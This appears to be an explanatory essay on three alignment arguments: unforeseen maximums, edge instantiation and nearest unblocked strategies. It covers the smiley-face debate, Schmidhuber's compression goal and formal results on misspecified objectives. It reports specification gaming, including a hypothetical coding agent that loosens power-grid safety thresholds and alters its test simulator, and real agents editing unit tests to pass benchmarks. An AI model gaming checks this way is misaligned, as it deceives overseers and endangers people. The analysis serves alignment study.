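# Edge instantiation, unforeseen maximums and nearest unblocked strategies as three separate arguments

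## The setting in which the three claims were made

Unforeseen maximums, edge instantiation and nearest unblocked strategies are three ways a computer system that searches for the best-scoring course of action may choose one its designers would reject. The ideas belong to AI alignment, the study of how to build artificial intelligence that does what people intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote about them in the mid-2010s on the website Arbital. The three have different mechanisms, and a remedy for one can fail to fix the others, but many people treat them as a single general worry that a powerful machine will follow its instructions to the letter with absurd results.

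### Terms

The objective, U, is the score that a designer sets or trains a system to make as high as possible. The intended value, V, is what the designer wants and judges the result by. A maximizer picks the option with the highest expected score on U, which is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

For example, a car's route planner might have the objective of reaching the office in as few minutes as possible. The driver also wants to get there quickly, but without being fined or endangering anyone. The driver can think of two routes, the motorway, which takes 34 minutes on an average morning, and the coast road, which takes 41. The driver therefore predicts that the planner will choose the motorway. But the planner searches the whole map and finds a 29-minute route through a housing estate, past a primary school as the children arrive. That route scores highest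 on U but poorly on V.

The two routes the driver thought of are the considered options. Every route that the planner can find and the car can drive is a reachable option. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* uses Π_N for the considered options, Π_M for the reachable ones, π for a single option, and E[U | π] for the expected score from carrying it out. The children's safety is an omitted variable, something the driver cares about but the objective leaves out. If the driver responds by banning the road past the school, the ban is a patch, meaning a prohibition, cap or penalty that excludes one bad option.

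A wide search is not a fault in itself. The planner could also have found a bypass that the driver had never heard of and that was faster and safer than the motorway, and people buy route planners hoping for such routes. Harm requires a reachable option that the designer did not consider and that has a high U and a low V. How far the reachable options extend beyond the considered ones depends on the domain. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) illustrates this with chess. A novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that the program will not knock the board over.

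### The smiling faces

The usual illustration of all this began as a serious proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He expected machines far more intelligent than people within about a century and wanted them to be safe. He distrusted rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics because rules are ambiguous, and he disliked the thought of "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) suggested giving the machines emotions instead. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more complex machines as their basic values, so that human happiness reinforced the machines' behavior and unhappiness discouraged it. The machines would also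 learn to predict future happiness, and measures such as health and wealth, and would treat those predictions as values too.

This scheme is richer than the goal of making humans smile, which is how Yudkowsky later summarized it in *Edge instantiation*. Hibbard even warned against reducing the machines' values to a single number like average human happiness, since a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. He had noticed and avoided one bad option that would score highly, and the argument that followed was over whether there were others.

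In 2006 Yudkowsky quoted the proposal in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume that the philosopher Nick Bostrom was co-editing. Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence with such values would end up covering the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". If the objective counts whatever the recognizer classes as a smile, and the system can build things molecule by molecule, then a microscopic picture adds as much to the score as a smiling person does, uses far less matter, and doesn't require anyone to be happy or alive.

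Hibbard (2006) rejected this in *Re: Two draft papers*, an email of 5 June. He argued that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, engineers will be able to build recognizers more accurate than any human, and that such a recognizer would never mistake a molecular picture for a human expression. In his view, Yudkowsky had assumed a poor implementation and then blamed the idea. He added that in a 2004 paper he had already replaced the fixed recognizer with one that keeps learning, reinforced by the agreement of the people it currently recognizes.

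Yudkowsky replied the next day in *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), arguing that the word "fooled" assumed a standard that the machine does not have. The trained recognizer is the machine's only standard, so the machine has no other way to detect that the recognizer is wrong. While the machine is weak, it cannot make molecular faces, so it is never corrected for counting them. Once it can make them, its makers' frowns have almost no weight against the enormous number of tiny faces. He saw no relevant difference in the 2004 version.

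Two years later, Yudkowsky explained the underlying point about learning in more detail in *Magical Categories*, using a story about US Army researchers who trained a neural network on 100 photographs, 50 of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. The network then sorted another 100 photographs perfectly but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The tank pictures had been taken on cloudy days and the forest pictures on sunny ones, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Yudkowsky admitted that he had never found the story's source and that it might not be true, so it is not evidence for his point.

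The accompanying arithmetic does not depend on the story. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, which allows 2^65536 different images. A concept such as "smile" classifies each image as yes or no, so there are 2^(2^65536) possible concepts. An immense number of these fit any realistic set of labeled examples, including some that count molecular faces as smiles and some that do not. Which one the machine learns depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to favor some generalizations over others. Good training examples therefore do not guarantee the right concept. This does not show that a given learner will pick a wrong one, however, because we cannot infer the learner's bias from the number of possible concepts.

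Yudkowsky's second objection applies even if the recognizer matches Hibbard's own idea of a smiling human face in every case. He wrote that a powerful enough system would then wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. This problem comes from maximizing a correctly measured quantity, so Hibbard's appeal to superhuman recognition does not address it.

Hibbard conceded an error in September 2012. *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012) explained that by 2008 his proposal had changed to valuing people's "long-term life satisfaction", and that a machine with this goal would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. He credited the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey with identifying the general problem, and referred readers to his newer paper as the replacement. He still thought the claim about tiny faces was mistaken, and now also considered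 it moot.

However, his admitted error looks much like Yudkowsky's second objection. In both, the machine measures human contentment accurately and increases it by altering the humans. The two men's views ended up closer than their tone suggests. They agreed that maximizing an accurate measure of happiness could end badly, but still disagreed about whether a very capable recognizer would accept a molecular picture as a smile. Nobody had built such a recognizer, and neither man had experimental evidence.

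### The Arbital pages

The three claims got their names in pages written for Arbital, which again use the smiley-face example. According to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, Arbital's founders meant it as a successor to Wikipedia and gave up the project in 2017. By then Yudkowsky had written about 250,000 words for it. The LessWrong team's *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* dates the writing to about 2015 to 2017 and lists Nate Soares and Paul Christiano among the other contributors. The page on edge instantiation was last edited on 12 March 2016 and refers to the other two ideas, one by its older name, "nearest unblocked neighbor", so all three existed by then. The pages have been on LessWrong, a discussion forum, since early 2025.

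In brief, the claims are these:

- Unforeseen maximum: a system that searches more widely than its designer did may find an option that scores higher on U than anything the designer considered. If that option is bad by V, the designer was wrong to expect good results from maximizing U.
- Edge instantiation: the highest-scoring option tends to lie at an extreme of the option space, far from the ordinary cases the designer had in mind. Strange results are therefore something to expect in advance, and more than the bad luck of a vague instruction.
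- Nearest unblocked strategy: after a designer patches the objective to exclude a bad option, the best remaining option is often a similar one just outside the patch. Whatever made the first option score well usually makes its neighbors score well too.

The smile story can illustrate all three claims. A designer who pictures a helpful machine earning smiles from grateful users has not considered molecular faces, which outscore every option the designer did consider. The faces are tiny because making each one as small as possible produces the most smiles from a fixed amount of matter. If the designer then forbids any face less than a millimeter wide, the best remaining plan is probably to make faces slightly wider than a millimeter. Because the story fits all three claims, it does little to distinguish them, and the original pages classify edge instantiation as a special case of the unforeseen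 maximum.

### Two assumptions behind all three

The first assumption is the orthogonality thesis, that an agent of any level of intelligence can pursue any kind of goal. Being better at finding options does not make an agent prefer the ones people would call good. A superintelligence might know that no human regards a molecular picture as a smile, and might predict the horrified reaction in detail, while the picture still counted as a smile under its objective. Knowing what the designer meant changes the agent's choice only if its objective gives that knowledge some weight.

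The orthogonality thesis is strictly about what is possible. The three claims also rely on Yudkowsky's further premise that most possible objectives give no weight to what the designer meant unless someone deliberately builds that in. A critic can accept the thesis and still doubt this premise for a particular design, arguing that its engineers will build in some respect for intentions or that its training will produce it. That dispute is about engineering, and the orthogonality thesis alone cannot settle it.

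The other assumption is the complexity of value, which holds that what people want has no short description. Arbital compares the search for a simple objective that captures V to the search for a 1,000-byte program that prints something close to the text of *Hamlet*. There is no reason to expect that one exists. People overlook the difficulty because their words are short. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* uses the example of "poisonous", a single word for a region of chemical space so irregular that describing it exactly in terms of molecules would be extremely complicated. Hibbard's "smile" also relied on a lot of unspoken judgment about which smiles are worth having.

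If value were simple, the designer could write V out in full and use it as the objective U. The system could then optimize U to any extreme, because the highest-scoring option would be the one the designer most wanted. U would omit no variable that the optimization could harm, and the designer would have nothing to patch.

Complexity alone does not quite imply the bad outcome, because a long description can have a short approximation that works tolerably well. Arbital therefore adds a separate claim, the fragility of value, that V has a narrow peak among the outcomes a superintelligence could bring about and drops quickly on either side. Readers who find the conclusion too strong may think they doubt complexity when they actually doubt fragility.

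Complexity is a stronger argument against an objective that a person writes down in a few lines than against one learned from examples. Hibbard proposed machines that would learn their objectives, which could then be as complex as the data support. Arbital describes learning as useful but not sufficient, because the maximum of a large learned function may also lie somewhere that nobody foresaw, especially after the system becomes more capable.

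### Three neighboring terms

Perverse instantiation is Bostrom's term for when a system satisfies the wording of its goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. The term describes only the outcome, so it covers many different mechanisms.

Goodhart's curse is Yudkowsky's name for a combination of two older ideas. One is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. The other is the optimizer's curse, that whoever picks the highest of many imperfect estimates tends to pick an overestimate. Together, they imply that a search for very high U also selects for options where U overstates V.

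A context disaster occurs when a system behaves well while it is weak or confined and does harm once it has more options. *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* notes that the current word for this is "misgeneralization". Hibbard's machine would be an example if it could at first produce smiles only by pleasing people and later learned to build with molecules. The logic is nearly the same as that of an unforeseen maximum, except that the gap is between the options the system had during development and those it has afterward, rather than between the options the designer thought of and those the system can reach. A designer can therefore run into an unforeseen maximum without a context disaster, by trusting an argument on paper about what maximizing U would lead to, before any machine has run.

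## Unforeseen maximums: the best-scoring option is one the designer did not list

An unforeseen maximum begins with a designer's prediction of what a system will do. Arbital sets the argument out in roughly these steps:

1. Among the considered options, Π_N, the designer finds that π₁ has the highest expected score: E[U | π₁] ≥ E[U | π] for every π in Π_N.
2. The designer also judges that π₁ would do good, raising the intended value above what it would otherwise be: E[V | π₁] > E[V].
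3. The designer concludes that a system maximizing U will do π₁, and builds one.
4. The system searches the reachable options, Π_M. These include π₁, but also an option π₀ that is not in Π_N and scores higher: E[U | π₀] > E[U | π₁].
5. π₀ does much less good than π₁, or does harm: E[V | π₀] ≪ E[V | π₁].

The designer may have done the first two steps correctly, ranking every considered option and judging the winner. The mistake is in step 3, which treats the best option in Π_N as the best in Π_M.

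### Schmidhuber's compression goal

Arbital's main example comes from a talk that Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher at the Swiss institute IDSIA, gave at the Singularity Summit in October 2009. Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for finding shorter descriptions of what it has observed. Because the reward is for improvement, the agent gains nothing from data it can already compress fully. The New Atlantis (2009), a magazine that covered the talk live, reported the example of a robot in a dark room. The room is boring because nothing is left to discover there. Music offers more because a listener keeps finding patterns in it. The theory treats both science and art as compression. A physical law replaces a long table of observations, and a good caricature reduces a famous face to a few lines.

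Yudkowsky replied from the audience that building a certain kind of device would score far higher. The device would take a long string of 1s, encrypt it with a secret key, show the agent the result, and later reveal the key. The encrypted string looks random, so the agent has to store it bit by bit. Once the agent has the key, it can replace the whole record with the key and an instruction to encrypt that many 1s. If the string is a billion bits long and the key is 256 bits, the record shrinks to perhaps a few thousand bits, including the encryption program. The device can then start again with a new key.

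In Arbital's terms, U is the gain in compression, and π₁ is doing science and art, which Schmidhuber valued and thought would score best. The device is π₀, which scores higher on U than π₁ even though nobody learns anything from it.

Schmidhuber's formula already excluded two degenerate options, the dark room and pure static, because an agent makes no progress on data that it can predict completely or cannot predict at all. The device avoids both exclusions by producing data that looks like static and later turns out to be as regular as the dark room.

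It is less clear that he recommended compression gain as the best and most moral utility function for an AI, as Arbital claims. The report in The New Atlantis describes a theory of curiosity, art and humor, but mentions neither that recommendation nor Yudkowsky's question. It is safest to treat the example as an argument about a hypothetical designer who makes compression gain a system's entire objective.

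Even then, whether the device scores best depends on how the objective measures a description. *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) analyzes a similar objection by Steve Rayhawk. A pseudorandom generator expands a secret seed of n bits into 2n bits that look random. An agent that later sees the seed can store it and the short generator program instead of the output, which saves about n bits, and n can be arbitrarily large.

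Suppose the objective counts only the length of a description and ignores how long a computer takes to unpack it. The agent can then do without the seed by storing roughly the first n bits of the sequence and a program that tries all 2^n seeds until one reproduces those bits. That description is already about n bits long, so revealing the seed would not shorten it.

Looks calculated that the seed saves only about log n bits if the objective instead adds the logarithm of the running time. This seems too low, because trying every seed takes about n × 2^n steps, which adds n + log n to the total, and the agent still has to store the n-bit opening. That makes about 2n, no better than storing the sequence outright, so the seed would save about n bits. Looks concluded that the problem remains for the agents Schmidhuber had in mind, which have limited computing power and cannot try every seed. He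 suggested weighting the data by importance, giving books and faces some value and such sequences none.

Researchers still use the idea of compression progress. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, proposed using it to choose what a self-improving system should study next. Under two of the three standard assumptions they tried about where data come from, the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the gap since the last one. All else being equal, the system should therefore prefer whatever has yielded progress most recently. A device that revealed a new key every hour would always look promising by that rule. But Herrmann and Schmidhuber use the measure to choose study material, so a system that kept studying the device would waste computing time. That is much less serious than having the device as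 its highest purpose.

### Three premises

The argument requires three premises to all be true: the designer's list of options is incomplete, the system's search covers options outside that list, and U and V assign different values to the option the search finds.

A short list of options will probably omit the best one, even if the list is drawn at random. Suppose a system can reach 1,000 options, each with a different score, and the designer considers a random 20 of them. Each option has a 2% chance of being listed, so the best one is missing 98% of the time. The best of k random draws from N options ranks, on average, at position (N + 1)/(k + 1). Here that is 1,001/21, or about 48th, so on average about 47 unlisted options score higher than the best listed one. The designer would need to list 500 options to have an even chance of including the best.

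These numbers hold whatever U measures, and they do not imply any harm. If U and V are identical, the designer has a 98% chance of being pleasantly surprised. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 options are harmful and harmfulness is unrelated to score. The best option is then harmful 10% of the time, and both harmful and missing from the list 9.8% of the time. Expecting a higher figure requires some reason to think that high-scoring options are more likely to be harmful.

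An example from a 2016 talk by Yudkowsky, abridged in MIRI's *AI Alignment*, shows the role of the search most clearly. A robot gets a score of 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Its owner also cares about not flooding the workshop and not killing anyone. If the robot can only leave the cauldron full or leave it empty, those omitted variables hardly matter, because the owner prefers a full cauldron and the objective scores it higher. Once the robot can also keep pouring in bucket after bucket, a high score no longer means the owner gets what they want, even though the objective omits the same variables as before.

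The system can find an option the designer missed without searching more options than the designer did. A program that checks ten options can surprise a designer who considered a thousand, if one of the ten is not among the thousand.

U can also differ from V when nothing is unforeseen. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) examines objectives that reward a means as though it were an end. In its three-state example, an agent waits in a common state worth 0, passes through an intermediate state worth −1, and reaches a goal state worth a large amount M, after which it returns to the common state. At each step in the common state, the agent moves on with small probability ε.

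Take M = 100 and ε = 1/100. A full cycle lasts 102 steps on average and yields a true reward of 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer, knowing that the intermediate state leads to the goal, mistakenly gives it a score of 5. An agent that cycles as intended scores (100 + 5)/102, or about 1.03 per step. An agent that enters the intermediate state and stays there scores 5 per step, so a maximizer stays. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible in this environment. The agent has only two actions, to move or to stay, so a designer could list every fixed plan by hand and see the problem in advance.

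The premises don't determine where the best-scoring option lies. Schmidhuber's device is bizarre, but the route past the school in the earlier example is an ordinary street that was missing from the driver's list. Edge instantiation is the further claim that maxima tend to lie at extremes.

### Why real lists are not random

Designers look for options that would work, so their lists are better than random ones. A strong chess player who considers only three legal moves will often have the best one among them. The 98% in the example above is much too high for a designer who knows the subject well.

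People also look for options they would like. Arbital calls the result "missing the weird alternative". When people are asked how a machine might produce smiles, they think of ways they would approve of, because that is how they search when making their own plans. On this account, Schmidhuber overlooked the encrypted streams because they were strange and less attractive to him than science. In MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky says people's brains tend to throw out options that seem ridiculous or rank low in their own preferences.

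The habit of listing only harmless options matters most when the list is long. Suppose 100 of 1,000 options are harmful, harm is unrelated to score, and the designer lists 900. If the 900 are a random draw, the best option is missing from the list 10% of the time and harmful in a tenth of those cases, so the risk of a harmful surprise is 1%. If the 900 are exactly the harmless options, the best option is still missing 10% of the time, but it is harmful in every such case, so the risk is 10%. With only 20 options listed, the risk is 9.8% for a random draw and 10% for a list of harmless options, because almost every option is missing either way.

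The evidence that people habitually overlook weird or unattractive options is anecdotal. Schmidhuber missed the device, and Hibbard did not consider molecular faces when he proposed machines that value human happiness. But Hibbard did notice that a machine could raise average happiness by letting unhappy people die, and Schmidhuber's theory dealt with static and the dark room, so people can evidently think of some of these options. Yudkowsky also picked these cases because someone had missed something, so we can't use them to estimate how often people do.

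A simpler explanation is that most options are hard to think of, whether good or bad. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could ask people to list high-scoring ways to pursue an objective and then have a computer search for others. The options people missed should be worse by V than listed options with similar scores if the habit is real, and about as good if people are merely short of ideas.

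Arbital adds that some people have trouble accepting the criticism even after seeing the bad option, because they are attached to a noble goal, which it calls the apple pie problem. That may describe some people, but it is a poor argument in any particular dispute, because a designer might legitimately reject a proposed π₀ on the grounds that the system could not reach it or that it would score lower than the critic thinks.

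### Unforeseen maximums that do no harm

In 2026 an AI system found an option that specialists had missed for decades, and the specialists were delighted. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (square tables of numbers) takes about n³ arithmetic operations by the schoolbook method. Mathematicians compare faster methods by the upper bound they give on ω, the smallest power of n that the number of operations can approach. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed that ω is below 2.81. The later records came from refining Strassen's "laser method", starting from an identity that Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd published in 1990. According to *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026), this refinement lowered the bound only from 2.3755 to 2.371177.

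In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. The proof starts from identities for multiplying polynomials (*Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, 2026). The improvement is about 28 times as large as the one from 2.3755 to 2.371177. A second OpenAI paper, in November, presents a proof that no method has a smaller exponent, which would make this option the actual maximum.

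To compare this with the argument above, let U reward a lower exponent, provided a proof checker accepts the proof, and let V be a true and useful theorem about ω. A whole research field takes the designer's place, the refinements of the laser method are the options it considered, and the polynomial proof is π₀. The list was incomplete, and the search found an option outside it. But there was little room for U to diverge from V. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's October results, records that the proof has a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so a plausible but faulty argument would score nothing.

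A checker guarantees only the statement it is given. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, reports that the paper on the November result covers methods that use division, while the Lean version covers only methods without it. Someone who took Lean's approval to cover the whole paper would be mistaken about what U measured.

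The verdict also depends on whose intended value we use. An engineer who asked for the lowest exponent because they wanted faster software would have been disappointed. The October proof constructs no algorithm and, as quoted in the survey, offers "no competitive finite matrix size". *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* has since supplied an explicit algorithm with the same exponent, but the exponent still describes only what happens as matrices grow without limit. The result was a triumph for the mathematicians, but for the engineer it has a high U and a low V, though it does no harm.

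The November paper also contained an unexpected result that its objective did not measure. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found it while reading the proof. By their analysis, one step shows that a circuit of logic gates needs at least n(log n)^a gates, for some positive constant a, to check whether a list of n items contains a duplicate. For general circuits and similar problems, researchers had been stuck at bounds proportional to n since the early 1970s. OpenAI had not announced the result, and Zamir said it was unclear whether anyone on the team had noticed its importance. U differed from V here too, but fortunately the proof was worth more than a score based on the exponent would show.

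### How much a safe objective has to specify

Most objectives have no proof checker. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) asked how much information about V a designer must put into U for a very capable maximizer to be safe.

Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its objective counts outages and checks that the code passes periodic tests in a simulator. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, which are triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that the code keeps passing. This reduces outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. They compare this to reports of real coding agents that improve their benchmark scores by modifying unit tests, which are small checks that code works. Now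 that such reports exist, a careful developer would list tampering with tests as an option in advance, so it would no longer be unforeseen, although U would still differ from V.

In their model, the designer's preferences V assign each possible outcome a number between −1 and 1. The designer supplies an objective U, which also scores outcomes, regardless of the actions that produced them. The designer has to fix U without knowing which outcomes will turn out to be reachable. The system then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected U.

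The model defines a catastrophe using two baselines. The first is a policy chosen with no knowledge of V or the environment. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but leaves the world as it was. The second is a highly capable system that maximizes an arbitrary objective, such as the score an untrained network gives to camera images. It might make the world unrecognizable to raise that score. The model is meant for settings where the second baseline is much worse than the first. The designer sets a safety threshold s between the two, and an expected V below s counts as catastrophic.

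The main theorem gives the minimum information that a safe U must carry about V:

I(V; U) ≥ (1/p) × D(s ‖ q)

I(V; U) is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing U reduces uncertainty about V. To find p, take each outcome, ask how likely a capable system would be to achieve it by trying, averaged over possible environments, and use the highest answer. The number q is the average V that results from maximizing the best arbitrary objective, plus half its standard deviation. D measures how far apart two probabilities are:

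D(s ‖ q) = s log₂(s/q) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − q))

A toy case in the paper shows where the formula comes from. Suppose, for illustration, that each outcome independently has a 1% chance of being safe and a one-in-1,000 chance of being reachable, while an uninformed policy is safe 90% of the time. We get the same chances if we sort all the outcomes at random into 1,000 groups and make only one randomly chosen group reachable. The designer must write U before learning which group that is. The system will choose the highest-scoring outcome in that group, so U must rank a safe outcome highest in every group.

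If the designer wants the system's choice to be safe half the time, each group requires at least D(0.5 ‖ 0.01), or about 2.3 bits of information. Information about one group doesn't help with the others, so 1,000 groups require at least 2,300 bits. The full theorem has the same structure: D grows with the difficulty of identifying one safe outcome, and 1/p is roughly the number of alternatives the designer must cover in case the others are unavailable.

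The number of bits required depends on p and q, and the theorem does not give their values. If p is one in a million and q is 0.01, a safety level of one half requires about 2.3 million bits. A person's choice between two outcomes carries at most one bit, so this would take at least 2.3 million comparisons, which a large company could collect. If p is one in a billion and q is 2^−1000, the requirement is about 500 billion bits, and no company could collect that many comparisons. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues informally estimate that one outcome might take terabytes to specify and that a sufficient plan might list millions or billions of outcomes.

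The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible gives no information about another that differs from it by a single atom. This is the most extreme form of complexity of value, because there are no general rules to learn. In reality, a short rule such as "nobody dies" correctly marks a huge number of outcomes as bad. The theorem further assumes that V is independent of which outcomes the system can bring about.

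A second theorem relaxes the assumption that outcomes are independent. Outcomes now fall into known groups, with V constant within a group and independent between groups. The bound keeps its form, but p is now the chance of reaching a group. Reaching any member counts as reaching the group, so groups can be much easier to reach than single outcomes, and the required information can be much smaller.

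Marklund and colleagues argue that this will not help much in practice. If actions have deterministic results and similar outcomes are always reachable or unreachable together, a group is no easier to reach than one of its members. This depends heavily on the second condition. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being reachable. If all or none are reachable, 1/p remains a million. If their chances are independent, at least one is reachable about 63% of the time, and 1/p falls to about 1.6. Real outcomes presumably lie in between, so the theorem does not show how much generalization would help.

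The third theorem concerns limited optimization. The system starts from a random choice among the uninformed policies that do best on average. It then moves toward policies with higher U, but is penalized for moving far from its starting point. A parameter λ sets how strongly it optimizes. If two starting policies have expected scores of 0.6 and 0.4, setting λ = 1 raises the probability of choosing the better one from 50% to about 55%.

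Under the theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' law, some objective and some positive λ will do better than the uninformed baseline however few bits the designer can provide, as long as the starting policies are not all equally good. In the proof, U is mostly random noise with a faint copy of V added. The noise favors no policy on average, so performance at first improves at a rate proportional to how much the starting policies differ in V. The guaranteed improvement may be tiny, and the theorem does not specify which λ to use.

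The lower bound is also weaker than the paper's title might suggest. It is only a necessary condition, so an objective can contain enough information and still have a terrible maximum. It concerns an average over possible preferences and environments, so a system can fall short of the threshold without causing a disaster. In the toy case, a system that is safe 45% of the time fails a threshold of one half. The bound also assumes a system that knows its environment perfectly and maximizes exactly. The third theorem covers gentle optimization, but there is no estimate of the capability between these two cases at which the benefits turn to harm.

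Finally, the bound applies to an objective that the designer fixes in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the objective as the designer watches the system and the system asks questions. In the toy case, a designer who could wait to learn which of the 1,000 groups was reachable would need about 2.3 bits instead of 2,300.

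## Edge instantiation: the best-scoring option lies at an extreme

Edge instantiation is Yudkowsky's claim that an unforeseen maximum tends to lie at an extreme. The molecular smiles, for example, are tiny because of this tendency. A designer whose only problem was vague wording could get lucky, but the tendency toward extremes makes the error's direction predictable.

"Edge" has two meanings in this argument. An option can lie on a boundary, where some quantity is as high or as low as it can go, or it can be strange, meaning that it looks nothing like the cases the designer had in mind. Options often have one property without the other. A car doing exactly the speed limit on an empty motorway is on a boundary but isn't strange, while a medium-sized molecule with moderate properties may have a structure that no chemist has ever seen. Mathematics can show when a maximum must lie on a boundary,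 but strangeness depends on what people are used to, and harm depends on the intended value, V.

### Corners and middles

Suppose a workshop has 10 hours to divide between two products, and earns 3 per hour from product A and 2 per hour from product B. It earns the most, 30, by spending all 10 hours on A, and any split between the two earns less.

The same thing happens with any number of variables if the objective is linear, meaning each unit of a variable always adds the same amount to the score, and the options form a bounded region with flat sides, like a polygon. Every point in such a region is a weighted average of its corners, and its score is the same weighted average of the corners' scores. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so at least one corner scores as high as any point in the region. If corners tie for the best score, the points between them score equally well.

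The proof also covers convex objectives, where returns increase with scale, because an average of several options then scores no higher than the average of their scores. If the region has curved sides, the proof uses extreme points instead of corners. An extreme point is a point that does not lie between two other points of the region, such as any point on the rim of a disc.

The proof fails for concave objectives, where returns diminish. If the workshop instead earns 3√a + 2√b from a hours on A and b hours on B, its best plan is about 6.9 hours on A and 3.1 on B, which earns 11.4, compared with 9.5 for spending all the time on A. This plan is still on one boundary, since it uses all 10 hours. If more of a resource always raises the score, the best plan uses all that is available. A maximum lies inside the region only if the objective starts to fall past some point, as it does for a heating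 system that scores best at 20 °C.

Engineers tend to expect an optimum to lie away from the extremes. *Akin's Laws of Spacecraft Design*, a list of maxims by the aerospace engineer David Akin, says that the optimum in nature is almost always somewhere in the middle and advises distrusting claims that it is at an extreme. Cook (2015), in *Natural optima occur in the middle*, contrasted this with linear programming, the standard method for linear objectives, which always finds an optimum at a corner. Cook's explanation is that many things are roughly linear over a useful range but not near the extremes, which moves the optimum inward. When a model does put the optimum at an extreme, the cause may be something unrealistic in the model.

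A reader of Cook's post quoted Richard Feynman's advice to choose gears from the middle of the catalog, because the ones with the most teeth are hard to make and the ones with the fewest break easily. The gears show how Akin's rule and edge instantiation can both be right. Akin's rule describes the best option when the engineer accounts for every drawback, including breakage and difficulty of manufacture. Edge instantiation concerns objectives that leave drawbacks out. If the objective is only the number of teeth, the best gear is the one with the most teeth. An engineer who gets an extreme answer can check the model before acting on it, but a maximizer carries it out.

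Another reader half-jokingly defended Akin's rule by arguing that the boundary of a region has one dimension fewer than the interior, so a function chosen at random should almost always peak inside. This intuition gets weaker as the number of variables grows. If each of 100 variables has an independent 10% chance of reaching its limit, the chance that none does is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. Any complicated plan will therefore probably push some variable to its limit. That alone is no cause for alarm, and which variable reaches its limit matters much more.

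In a sense, nearly every maximizer also picks a corner. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarizes a 2024 account by Jacek Karwowski and colleagues of systems that act over many steps. We can describe such a system by how often it takes each action in each situation. Its expected score is linear in these frequencies, and the frequencies it can achieve form a region with flat sides. Optimization pushes the system toward a face of this region where U and V disagree. But the corners are just the plans that involve no randomness, such as taking the motorway every morning. So the corner theorem holds very widely in this form, but it gives no reason to expect anything strange.

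### What happens to omitted variables

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the best-known reason to expect harmful extremes. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), he considered a system that optimizes a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. Such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and the result may be very bad if people care about one of those variables. Yudkowsky's version is that maximizing human safety would drive human freedom to zero.

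The word "often" matters because not every omitted variable goes to an extreme. A variable does so when moving it helps with something the objective counts, usually because the two compete for the same time, money or material. If the variable has no connection to the objective, the system has no reason to change it. For example, changing the color of the car doesn't help a route planner find a better route. Sometimes pursuing the objective even protects an omitted variable. If a factory's output depends on healthy workers, a system that maximizes output will keep them fairly healthy even though its objective never mentions them.

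Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a model in which omitted variables always compete with included ones. A state of the world is a list of L attributes. People want more of each attribute, so their utility V rises with every one. A cost function C also rises with every attribute, and only states with C ≤ 0 are possible. Each attribute has a minimum value. The designer writes an objective U that rises with some attributes but omits at least one. The system then changes the world gradually, passing only through possible states, until U reaches its maximum.

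They prove (Theorem 1) that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. If an omitted attribute had settled above its floor, the system could lower it slightly, which would reduce the cost and leave room to raise one of the named attributes. The new state would be possible and would have a higher U, so the supposed final state could not have been the maximum.

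Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. The designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. V is the sum of these four attributes. Their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the page. If every floor is zero, V is highest when each attribute is 5, for a total of 20. If U includes only ad revenue and engagement, because they are easier to measure, U is highest with about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, which leaves V at about 14.1.

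The route to that maximum is also informative. Suppose the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being but little revenue or engagement, and the system raises the two named attributes together:

| Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | U | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| 7 each | 1 each | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.14 | 14.14 |

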